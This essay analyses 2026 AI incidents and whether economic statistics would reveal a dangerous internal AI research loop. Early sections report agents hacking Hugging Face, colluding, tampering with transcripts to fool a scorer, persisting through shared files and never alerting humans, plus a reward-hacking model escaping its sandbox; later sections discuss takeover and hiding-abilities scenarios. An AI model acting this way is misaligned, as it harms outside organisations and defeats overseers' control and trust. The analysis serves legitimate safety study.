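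Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others were inconsistent about what they refused to do. One agent that had found and shared the Hugging Face passwords vetoed another's proposal to email a researcher and ask for private data, calling it social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

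Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help a group that OpenAI had never meant to exist. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test but might help the others, and "recruiter" agents pressed those with little computing budget left to volunteer. Concern for their own scores does not explain this behaviour, which also counts against a simple drive for self-preservation. It also means that agents can pick up aims from one another that nobody gave them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists this spread of aims among four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, along with cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

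The evidence on deception is mixed. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of them as tests. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they left their reasoning visible. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide from people. A system scheming against its developers would probably have been more careful, though the same tampering skills would be useful to it.

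None of the agents warned a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. But nearly all of the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so they were not independent, and they had no obvious way to contact anyone. A lab therefore cannot assume that at least one agent in a large group will report the others.

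In July, Anthropic saw no evidence that a model had pursued its own goal in the company's incidents, and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also saw two alignment failures in them: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later view fits the facts better, because faulty test settings do not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

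Both companies trace the behaviour partly to training that rewards cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks on which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports the companies' explanation, but the training was far more concentrated than usual and the attacks were simulated, so it doesn't show how much such training contributed to the real incidents.

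OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. This is more reassuring for customers than for work inside a lab, where staff often use models without those protections.

### Ability and persistence

The incidents leave little doubt that internal models can attack outside networks. The OpenAI agents found and combined previously unknown software flaws, and METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have. They divided the work, shared tools and developed a way to sign messages so that others could not impersonate them.

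The agents also made many mistakes. They misjudged the scorer, confidently predicted events that did not happen, triggered false alarms and overwrote one another's work. By 13 July they had still not achieved their main goal of finding a general way to get past the scorer they imagined. Breaking into a company's systems is also much easier than keeping access while the company tries to remove the intruder. Hugging Face ended the access within days, and the incident did not test whether agents could survive outside the lab for long.

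The agents refused to give up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A person would probably have reported that the tasks were broken.

The other was that the group continued after its individual members had stopped. Each agent's run ended when its time or budget ran out, but some left files for later agents, and a later wave found the board and adopted its methods. When OpenAI's repairs wiped an earlier board in July, agents built another within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used what earlier agents had left. Work therefore passed from one system to another without any change to training, using only shared storage that nobody had cleaned. This crudely resembles the successor route.

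There is much less evidence about the quieter routes. These were hacking tests, so they were unlikely to reveal slightly poor safety research or biased advice to managers. METR's agreement with OpenAI also limited it to seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and did not investigate whether that model would have helped train later ones, for example by generating data.

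Commenters on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to these limits and to OpenAI's right to remove non-public information. One argued against calling the investigation independent. METR had already addressed part of this. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. It also admitted that it had chosen some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. The basic facts are fairly secure, because Hugging Face detected the break-in separately. The account of the agents' motives depends much more on data that OpenAI supplied and AI analysed.

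### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that this is the wrong way to measure it. He thinks a group of similarly misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and that capabilities are rising quickly. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

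The first part of the argument is sound. The agents stopped at Hugging Face partly because their runs ended and their access was cut, and few showed any restraint. A small loss caused by weak attackers is poor evidence of the loss stronger ones would cause.

The forecast also assumes that misalignment will not lessen as models become more capable and that defences will not keep up. There is some evidence against each assumption. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped, although a single case proves little and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had left a test running after an alert in June.

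A botnet like the one Amodei describes would also be highly visible. Damage of several hundred billion dollars is less than 1% of a year's world output, and people could in principle recover from it. The botnet would be a point of no return only if people could not regain control of the machines. A system that quietly shaped its successors could reach that point without causing any measurable damage.

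## Why economic milestones would not register this stage

A system that quietly shaped its own successors would be hard to detect in figures for growth, profit or employment. Those figures depend on what people buy and whom firms employ, and a model that only a lab's staff can use has no buyers. Whether people still get a warning depends mostly on how long internal research takes to produce something dangerous. If it takes several years, the economy has time to change first, but if it takes nine months, the statistics will probably come too late.

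### One internal system and the usual milestones

Suppose a model does all of a lab's AI research and has tripled the lab's pace of progress. Only the lab's staff can use the model. The lab expects a successor within the year, and nobody knows yet that the successor will have decisive abilities.

Forecasters who define transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration of economic growth usually follow Cotra. She took the number from the Industrial Revolution, when growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. World output now grows by 2–3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration means 20–30%, enough to double the economy in less than four years. Growth would not accelerate like this while the lab's model stayed inside the lab.

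However, Cotra's definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in his 2020 essay, assumes that people use the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". It therefore covers the software's potential effect on growth, so the lab's model might qualify even with no customers. But growth data alone could not show that it qualified. Someone with access would have to do work that is mostly measuring capability: test which jobs the model can do, work out what each copy costs to run, and estimate what would happen if businesses everywhere adopted it.

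A dangerous system could fail even this hypothetical version of the test if it were expensive to run. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Almost no employer would find it profitable, so it would not transform the economy even if the lab offered it to everyone. But one copy might still be worth the price to someone who wanted to win an election or a war.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for how gradual an AI takeoff is. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that checked the test against economic history, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year, and the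 one-year doubling requires 100%.

The lab's model would not change the ordinary growth of world output, which at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. If people lost control of the successor at that point, neither doubling in Christiano's test would have begun, so the test would have no result. Christiano meant the test to distinguish kinds of takeoff, so this doesn't defeat its purpose. But it makes the test a poor alarm, because an observer has to wait for the four-year doubling to finish.

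Even AI that is on sale can have little effect on total output until late. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and everything else. The AI-driven part can grow quickly for years while it is still too small to matter to the total. A reply to the LessWrong copy of the essay gives an example in which AI can do anything people can and its output triples every year. If human output stays constant, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in successive years, and then by 100%. If human output also grows a little, total output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, so this counts as a slow takeoff.

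The result depends on how fast AI output grows. If it grew tenfold each year instead of threefold, the first year in which total output doubled would begin with AI output at only an eighth of human output. Over the previous four years, AI would have added about 12% to total output, far less than a doubling.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People can apply that definition with confidence only once the transition is under way. Karnofsky therefore added a more detailed definition with three alternatives, any of which is enough:

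- AI can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit with driving such a transition.
- AI can do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

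Karnofsky's detailed definition depends partly on AI's capabilities and partly on its impact. The condition about jobs concerns what AI can do, so an internal model could satisfy it without replacing a single worker. The model might also satisfy the condition about scientists, but nobody could be sure until people had given the credit that condition requires, perhaps years later.

Profit is a worse guide, because a model used only inside the lab costs money to run and brings in no revenue. If a forecaster decides that powerful AI will have arrived when a developer earns $100 billion a year from it, using such a model moves the lab further from that threshold. Profit can also fall while models improve. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss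 of $567 million in the third, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

A milestone based on actual job losses would also miss the lab's model. If the lab had 5,000 employees and dismissed all of them, the United States would lose about 0.003% of its roughly 160 million jobs, much less than the margin of error in the monthly payroll survey. Economy-wide figures can miss much larger changes in one occupation. A commenter on *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* observes that GDP did not track the replacement of typists by computers, and asks which metrics would have shown it. Counts of typists would have shown it, but only to someone who knew to check that occupation.

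| Milestone | Result for a model that only the lab uses |
|---|---|
| World growth actually becomes ten times as fast | Not met |
| Growth would become ten times as fast if people used the model wherever profitable | Possibly met, but growth data cannot show it |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Neither doubling begins |
| A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | Not met until the transition happens |
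| AI can do most 2016 jobs at about human cost | Possibly met, but only tests can show it |
| A developer's profit passes a set amount | Not met, and the model's running costs reduce profit |
| Large job losses across the economy | Not met |

Cotra's more recent milestones do not depend on economic growth. She asked in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 what would happen to a field if all the people in it stopped working. At "adequacy", AI could still make some progress alone. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the field would go faster without people, as computer chess already does. She applied these milestones to AI research and to the production of chips, power and everything else that AI needs.

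The lab's model would have passed at least one of the three milestones for AI research without having any customers. Cotra thought that even this could go unnoticed, because no lab would hand its research over to AI that was only just adequate. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that, but said she would not be totally shocked to learn that adequacy had already been reached.

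### How national accounts value in-house AI

A lab's internal research does enter GDP. National accountants treat software that a firm makes for its own use as an investment, just as they treat a machine that a factory builds for itself. Since nobody buys the software, it has no sale price, so they generally value it by adding up what it cost to make.

International guidance applies this approach to AI. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, classifies AI systems as a special type of software. It values data a firm produces for itself at the cost of production. It also refers to valuing an AI program at its cost of production, and allows accountants to include the cost of a training database that has no other use. The chapter encourages countries to report AI separately within software. This would make AI investment easier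 to see, but the amounts would still reflect costs.

A United Nations background paper says that applying the sum-of-costs method more consistently may significantly affect estimates of GDP. The method values a model by the costs of producing it, which include wages, materials, wear on equipment and usually a normal return on the capital tied up in the work. None of these costs depends on how good the finished model is.

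Suppose a lab spends $20 billion on research this year and the same amount next year. In the second year, its internal model makes the research three times as productive. The accounts show $20 billion both times, which is about 0.07% of a $30 trillion economy. The spending contributes nothing to economic growth in the second year, because growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next, and the spending did not change.

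Automation could even reduce the recorded value of the research. If AI took over work that had cost $4 billion in salaries and used an extra $1 billion of electricity and chips, the lab's spending would fall from $20 billion to $17 billion. The accounts would show $3 billion less investment in software, even though the research went as fast as before or faster.

Statisticians could in principle correct for quality, as they already do for some products, counting a better computer at the same price as more output. If they counted the tripled progress in full, the lab's $20 billion of spending would become $60 billion of real investment, still only 0.2% of the economy. The research would therefore be hard to see partly because it is valued at cost and partly because one lab's research budget is small beside a national economy. Any large economic effects the model has will come from people using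 it or its successors outside the lab.

A fast loop raises a further accounting problem. Under the United Nations guidance, a fixed asset is something that firms use in production for more than a year. If a lab replaced its internal model every five months, no model would last that long, and a strict reading of the rule would count each one as an input used up in making something else. The draft says the same of short-lived data, but adds that statisticians may in practice have to estimate short-lived and long-lived data together. If they did the same with AI models, the speed of the loop would probably make little difference to the investment figures.

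Counting more in-house assets as investment can raise measured growth a little. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has made experimental estimates that do this for data and databases that firms produce for themselves. According to BEA's *Toward Economics Statistics On*, the change raises average growth from 2002 to 2024 by about 0.07 percentage points a year. That figure covers a whole class of assets across every industry. It reflects firms' growing spending on data, so it would not reveal that one firm had suddenly got much more from the same spending.

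### When the signal comes too late

An economic milestone gives no useful warning of a system if the lab's internal research reaches danger before the system's effects can reach the statistics. Measuring everything from the day the lab's staff start using the system, this happens when

time to danger < release delay + adoption delay + reporting delay

The release delay is the time until outsiders can use the system. The adoption delay is the time from then until they use it enough to change total output. The reporting delay is the time statisticians then need to publish that change.

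Suppose the lab releases the system after 4 months, and businesses take 12 more to use it on a scale that affects output. Statisticians then need another 1 to 4 months to report the effect, so it first appears in economic data between month 17 and month 20. If the successors that the system helps build become dangerous in month 9, the data come 8 to 11 months too late.

With a slower research loop, the order is reversed:

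| Danger arrives | First economic signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | Months 17–20 | Signal 8 to 11 months late |
| Month 18 | Months 17–20 | Between 1 month early and 2 months late |
| Month 30 | Months 17–20 | Signal 10 to 13 months early |

None of these numbers is a forecast. The release delay of 4 months is close to the 15 weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The reporting delay comes from how governments publish GDP. The first US estimate comes out about a month after each quarter ends, so a change on the last day takes about one month to appear and a change on the first day takes about four.

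The 12 months for adoption is the least certain number, and judging by earlier technologies, it may be too short. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, quoted a summary of the research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required firms to reorganise at considerable cost. A major new technology may therefore reduce output, productivity and employment at first. Someone watching for faster growth could see growth slow and conclude that the technology did not matter.

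Regulation can lengthen the delay too. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine unless it is powerful enough to upend politics. If so, strong AI tools could exist for years without making most people richer. Rules about drugs and building permits would not slow research inside a lab.

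The condition also uses the earliest possible signal, the first clear departure from normal growth. Forecasters' proposed milestones require far more. Growth of 20–30% would come later than a rise from 3% to 5%, and a four-year doubling takes four years to complete. A forecaster who waited for either could miss the danger even in the month-30 case.

People then need time to respond. If a government takes 6 months to agree on a policy and put it into effect, a signal 10 months before the danger leaves it 4 months to spare. If that process takes a year, the same signal is too late. The response would also have to deal with the lab's newest system, while the statistics would describe one from a year and a half earlier. In the growth model described earlier, with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, software efficiency doubles four times in about 20 months, so the lab's software would be 16 times as efficient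 by the time the original system appeared in the statistics.

If the lab never released the system, there would be no adoption and so no adoption delay to calculate. Its successors or other labs' models might eventually affect output. The condition covers only the system whose internal use marks the start of the period being measured, so weaker models already on sale could still provide a warning.

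### The economy and AI research in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is fast for a rich country, and business investment in AI contributed to it, but it is far below the 20–30% that Cotra's definition would require of the world economy.

Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0%. Hiring had stalled, but the figures did not show mass unemployment.

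The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $90 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Spending on construction is much larger than this, but most of the money pays for imports, which do not add to US output. Including the accompanying stock market boom, Furman put the gain at about 0.6%. He described the signs that AI was raising productivity as "debatable and not large".

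In the same year, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. This is compatible with the economic figures, which measure something different. Growth, productivity and unemployment would have been the same if Anthropic had tripled its pace with the same staff, chips and sales, or if METR was wrong and the pace had barely changed. Economic statistics therefore cannot show how much AI is speeding up research.

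Modest productivity figures are reasonable evidence that very powerful AI is far off if it has to spread through the economy before it matters, but they are much weaker evidence if a lab can reach it through internal research. Kokotajlo was already objecting to a version of this inference in 2020. People had told him that transformative AI could not be less than five years away, because AI would already be adding to growth if it were about to add a great deal.

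Investment and sales figures are informative. Spending on data centres shows how much investors expect to earn and how much computing power labs will soon have. More chips make faster internal research possible, so a very large build-out is some reason to pay attention. But spending does not show how a lab divides its chips between customers and research, or how much its models contribute to the research.

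Sales show that customers find released models useful. Fortune reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. When Cotra checked her 2025 predictions in Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue, which suggests that commercial use does not always lag behind capability. Even so, neither a twelvefold rise in revenue nor flat revenue would show whether a lab's best internal model was dangerous.

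Share prices respond faster than GDP because investors try to value future profits. When a reader suggested AI companies' shares as an alternative metric, Kokotajlo agreed that they were significantly better than world GDP, though still not great. Investors can respond only to what they know or guess, which may not include an unannounced model. They also have little reason to distinguish a highly profitable model that will later escape from one that won't.

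### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo argues that some set of AI abilities will speed up economic growth after a delay, and that some set, perhaps a different one, could cause a point of no return after its own delay. He thinks anyone who expects the two events to happen together has the burden of showing that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. He compares predicting AI from GDP trends to predicting fossil fuel use from trends in global temperature.

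He then argues that economic growth is a poor guide whether or not the important abilities arrive together. If they do, AI goes quickly from being able to do little to being able to do everything, and growth probably accelerates only shortly after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, the abilities needed for growth could come before or after the dangerous ones.

Several of Kokotajlo's reasons for thinking that danger could come first concern cost and speed. New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than people, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to direct a political faction. Companies may also have to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors before AI can accelerate the economy. Wars can be quicker, and his example is Cortés, who conquered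 Mexico in two years.

Kokotajlo thinks a misaligned system wins if it neutralises the people who would stop it, because time is then on its side, so it might not need to conquer anything. In 2020 he described that opposition as a small group of researchers who wrote blog posts. If a lab's safety method had failed, the resulting system would only have to persuade the lab's leaders that the method had worked, and many respected people would already be saying that it had. Such persuasion is similar to the influence over staff described earlier, and it would have no effect on GDP.

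That part of the argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2020. California and New York have laws covering the internal use of AI models, and employees of the leading labs have raised concerns. A system would have more people to persuade, though it might still need to persuade only those who decide whether to keep using it.

Kokotajlo also lists a scenario in which rival superpowers keep most of the world's best AI research off the market, so technology that could speed up growth doesn't. Christiano, replying to a list of these scenarios, put this one at perhaps 5%. A country that hoarded its AI would need a very large lead to stay ahead of a rival that used the same technology to grow. Another commenter thought that a smaller lead might be enough if money couldn't buy much faster progress, or if selling a technology showed competitors how it worked.

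Christiano's objection is weaker for a lab that holds a model back for nine months than for a country that does so for decades, because a rival gains little from faster growth over nine months. Labs also have the motive the commenter described, since a released model can help competitors.

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. He thinks a point of no return had already passed, because it was fairly clear whose culture would dominate the world and others could do little to change it. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

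Christiano disputed the economic half of this, arguing that growth already looked unusual by 1700, especially in the conquering countries. Britain's population, a rough guide to the size of its economy, grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. He said he would not be surprised by a modern equivalent in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and people recognise a new era of growth only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo concluded that the history supported his own case less than he had thought, though he still thought it plausible that there would be a larger gap between growth and the point of no return.

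In this precedent, growth in the leading countries would have given an earlier signal than growth in the whole world, and Kokotajlo agreed that it was the better metric. It would still not register a model inside a lab, for the accounting reasons above.

Kokotajlo also objected to using growth to define the speed of takeoff. He wanted to know whether people would get smaller failures to learn from, whether many different AI systems and projects would exist, how worried people would be, and how strange and fast-changing the world would become. He proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that these conditions held before the point of no return. A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding whether most powerful people expected the crucial ability within a year. Kokotajlo admitted that his definition is harder to measure than GDP, but it is closer to what determines whether people can respond.

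Growth may not track these conditions. In one of his scenarios, people are already alarmed by profitable weaker systems and have seen several failures that served as warnings, but growth has not yet risen because new technology takes years to affect world output. A misaligned system passes the point of no return during those years. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%, without stopping at 30%. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a later presentation, distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows.

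Kokotajlo still stood by the essay when he reviewed it about a year later. He thought a point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated, and that most of the risk from AI came from scenarios in which it did. His arguments show that growth is an unreliable guide to danger, but they do not establish these stronger claims. He lists ways that danger could come first, which does not show that it probably will. Some of the scenarios are also variations on one another, so the length of the list is weaker evidence than it seems.

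Christiano thought such scenarios less likely. He gave about a 25% chance that a one-year doubling of output would begin before a four-year doubling had finished. He gave perhaps a 10% chance that AI would be able to take over the world before it could speed up the economy, either because the skills needed for takeover were easier or because fewer people had to adopt them. He stressed that he had made these numbers up on the spot.

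Christiano also found the point of no return hard to define, because it depends on how much effort people are assumed to make to turn back. With unprecedented political will, he thought, they could probably still turn back until the economy was growing by more than 100% a year. If they carried on as they were, the outcome might have been settled long before anyone built advanced AI. He did not think the point was very likely to come before growth accelerated significantly under any reasonable definition.

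Kokotajlo reported that Christiano remained unconvinced after they discussed the essay. One of Christiano's reasons was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one exists. If adoption in the earlier example takes 3 months instead of 12, the first economic signal comes between month 8 and month 11, and a danger that arrives in month 9 may not come before it.

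## Would weaker AI change the economy first

Labs would build useful but weaker AI systems before they built a dangerous one. If businesses adopted the weaker systems widely, growth and employment could change years before the danger arrived. Several researchers expect something like this. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Weaker systems sold extremely well and helped speed up AI research, but they had not clearly raised productivity across the economy.

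### Christiano's continuity argument

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that the most powerful AI systems would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power as the smarter one would.

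He supports this with an argument about investment. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that only transformed the economy, and collected six months of "absurd profits". Investors would be unlikely to miss that opportunity.

History gives the argument some support. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that British GDP follows a smooth curve even through the Industrial Revolution, and that individual technologies usually improve smoothly too. But Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

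Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI takeover for decades, accepts that a slightly worse AI would come first but denies that it would have nearly the same effect. In his view, a system can have 95% of a later system's technology but less than 10% of its impact. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fraction of the speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

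Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting them for the ability to build technology, so this ability could jump when it appeared as a by-product. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a very large gain in generality, whatever evolution was selecting for.

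Since 2021, AI has developed more as Christiano expected. Anthropic describes its staff first copying short pieces of code from chatbots, then letting agents edit whole files, and now giving agents hours of work, which those agents can pass on to other agents. Customers bought the weaker tools as well as the stronger ones. Coding assistants were therefore useful at several stages before reaching their present ability, though this doesn't rule out a later jump.

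Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron produces k new ones on average. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 0.005% of the original if k is 0.999, but grows to about 22,000 times the original if k is 1.001. A slightly worse pile therefore produces almost none of the power of a working one.

The comparison works because a pile goes through a huge number of generations quickly, but a lab produces only a few generations of models a year. After ten generations, the two piles would differ by only 2%. The growth model described earlier behaves similarly. Raising r from 1.0 to 1.2 cuts the time for five doublings of software efficiency from 30 months to 23, which is a large difference but not a sudden explosion. A research loop that had just become able to accelerate indefinitely would look much like one that had not. This makes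 a sudden jump less likely, but it also means people could pass the threshold without noticing.

### How much warning a weaker system gives

Even if progress is continuous, the weaker system might come only shortly before the dangerous one. Yudkowsky complains that people hear "before" as five years when it could mean five days. Economic changes would serve as a warning only if businesses had enough time to adopt the weaker system and change how they work.

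Suppose the first model able to change the economy scores 30 points below the first dangerous model on a capabilities index. As in the earlier example, the lab releases it after 4 months and businesses take another 12 to use it on a large scale, so its economic effect begins in month 16.

| Pace of progress | Time between the two models | When the economic effect begins |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 24 months | 8 months before the danger |
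| 30 points a year | 12 months | 4 months after the danger |
| 60 points a year | 6 months | 10 months after the danger |

Progress is equally smooth in all three rows. The 30-point distance is invented, but the first two rates are close to Anthropic's pace before and after the acceleration that METR measured. If AI makes research faster, people have less time to learn from the weaker model.

Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* by comparing continuous progress to the side of Mount Everest, where every point is at nearly the same height as the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. The economy would change well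 before the end of that period if businesses adopted the first of these systems in 16 months, but not if they took four years.

Yudkowsky expects adoption to be slow mainly because of rules and institutions. When he wrote in 2021, scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining time was spent getting it to people. Flawless AI translation would not remove legal barriers to trade or hiring across borders. Many places restrict housebuilding, and he expects them to restrict AI that builds houses too. He therefore thinks world output will stay on its usual trend until a system powerful enough to ignore the rules kills everyone.

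A lab doesn't face these delays when it uses a model for its own research. Yudkowsky sketches a case in which a company uses an AI internally on about a dozen experiments. The AI's next version helps redesign itself, and the excited staff give it ten times the computing power. A later version learns to hide its abilities and builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. He offers this only as one example of how a useful precursor could exist without much economic impact.

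Christiano replies that deployment will get faster as AI improves. Weak AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, and systems in between should take an intermediate time. Governments may also loosen their rules if the gains are large enough. A country loses little by blocking a technology that adds a fraction of a percentage point to growth, but if it blocked AI while its neighbours were growing at 20% a year, it would quickly fall behind.

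Falling prices should also speed up adoption. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the AI that Kokotajlo imagined costing $10,000 an hour would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. Employers would then have to wait about two years for a system that a government or a lab might find worth using immediately. That is short compared with the time electricity took to spread, but longer than the nine months that internal research takes to become dangerous in the earlier example.

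### Whether a lab can afford to withhold its best model

A lab that needs money for chips is under pressure to sell good models, which should keep its public models close to its internal ones. Anthropic's finances show how strong this pressure can be. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equalled about 13 years of sales at that rate.

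Anthropic cannot easily get out of these commitments. A month earlier, when the known total was smaller, *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) described $518 billion of computing power that the company largely could not cancel. Anthropic can pay for this only if its sales keep growing or investors keep providing money.

Costs were already rising faster than sales. According to Nolan, operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. Anthropic attributed the increase to the short-term computing contracts and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Price cuts on new models and customer discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. This price war gives Anthropic good reason to offer customers its best product.

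All this makes it hard for a lab to keep its best models secret for years, but a delay of several months is much easier. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate without any sales. If withholding a model for nine months cost the company half its revenue, it would lose about $25.5 billion, or roughly a sixth of the money available. This leaves out payments due under its long-term contracts, so the real margin would be smaller.

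Anthropic has also shown that it can withhold a model while its sales grow. Its revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter, although the public did not get a model of the same class as Mythos Preview until 9 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* contrasts the company's claim that Mythos was too powerful for public release with its use of Claude to write most of its own code. Customers were willing to pay for older models while Anthropic's staff used a better one, but they might have been less willing if a rival had sold a clearly stronger model.

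The need for money can even favour internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and, by his account, told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. Investors who believe this might accept temporarily lower sales in exchange for faster research. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. It therefore did not need the money from releasing each model immediately.

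Yudkowsky expected the first dangerous system to be a research prototype, because prototypes are usually far ahead of anything a company can sell. At Anthropic, the gap between prototype and product is weeks to a few months, which is shorter than his description suggests. But even a short gap could be enough for a dangerous system to appear in the lab first, if the lab can make a lot of progress in that time.

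### Broad automation or research automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give a different reason to expect the economy to change first. They argue that AI that did ordinary work throughout the economy would be worth far more than AI that only did research, because research and development has supplied only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. They oppose the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by speeding up research, and find versions of it in the writing of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

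They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. Besides solving reasoning problems, a researcher has to pursue a goal over a long period, keep track of a great deal of information, and work with images and other material as well as text. They expect that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too. The market for AI workers would then be much larger outside research than inside it.

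This argument is strong on where the money will come from but weaker on danger, because the most dangerous use of AI need not be the most valuable. The figure of one fifth even helps explain why faster research might go unnoticed. If productivity grows by 2% a year and research supplies a fifth of that, doubling research's contribution raises growth to only 2.4%. AI research is a small part of all research, so doubling its pace alone would add much less.

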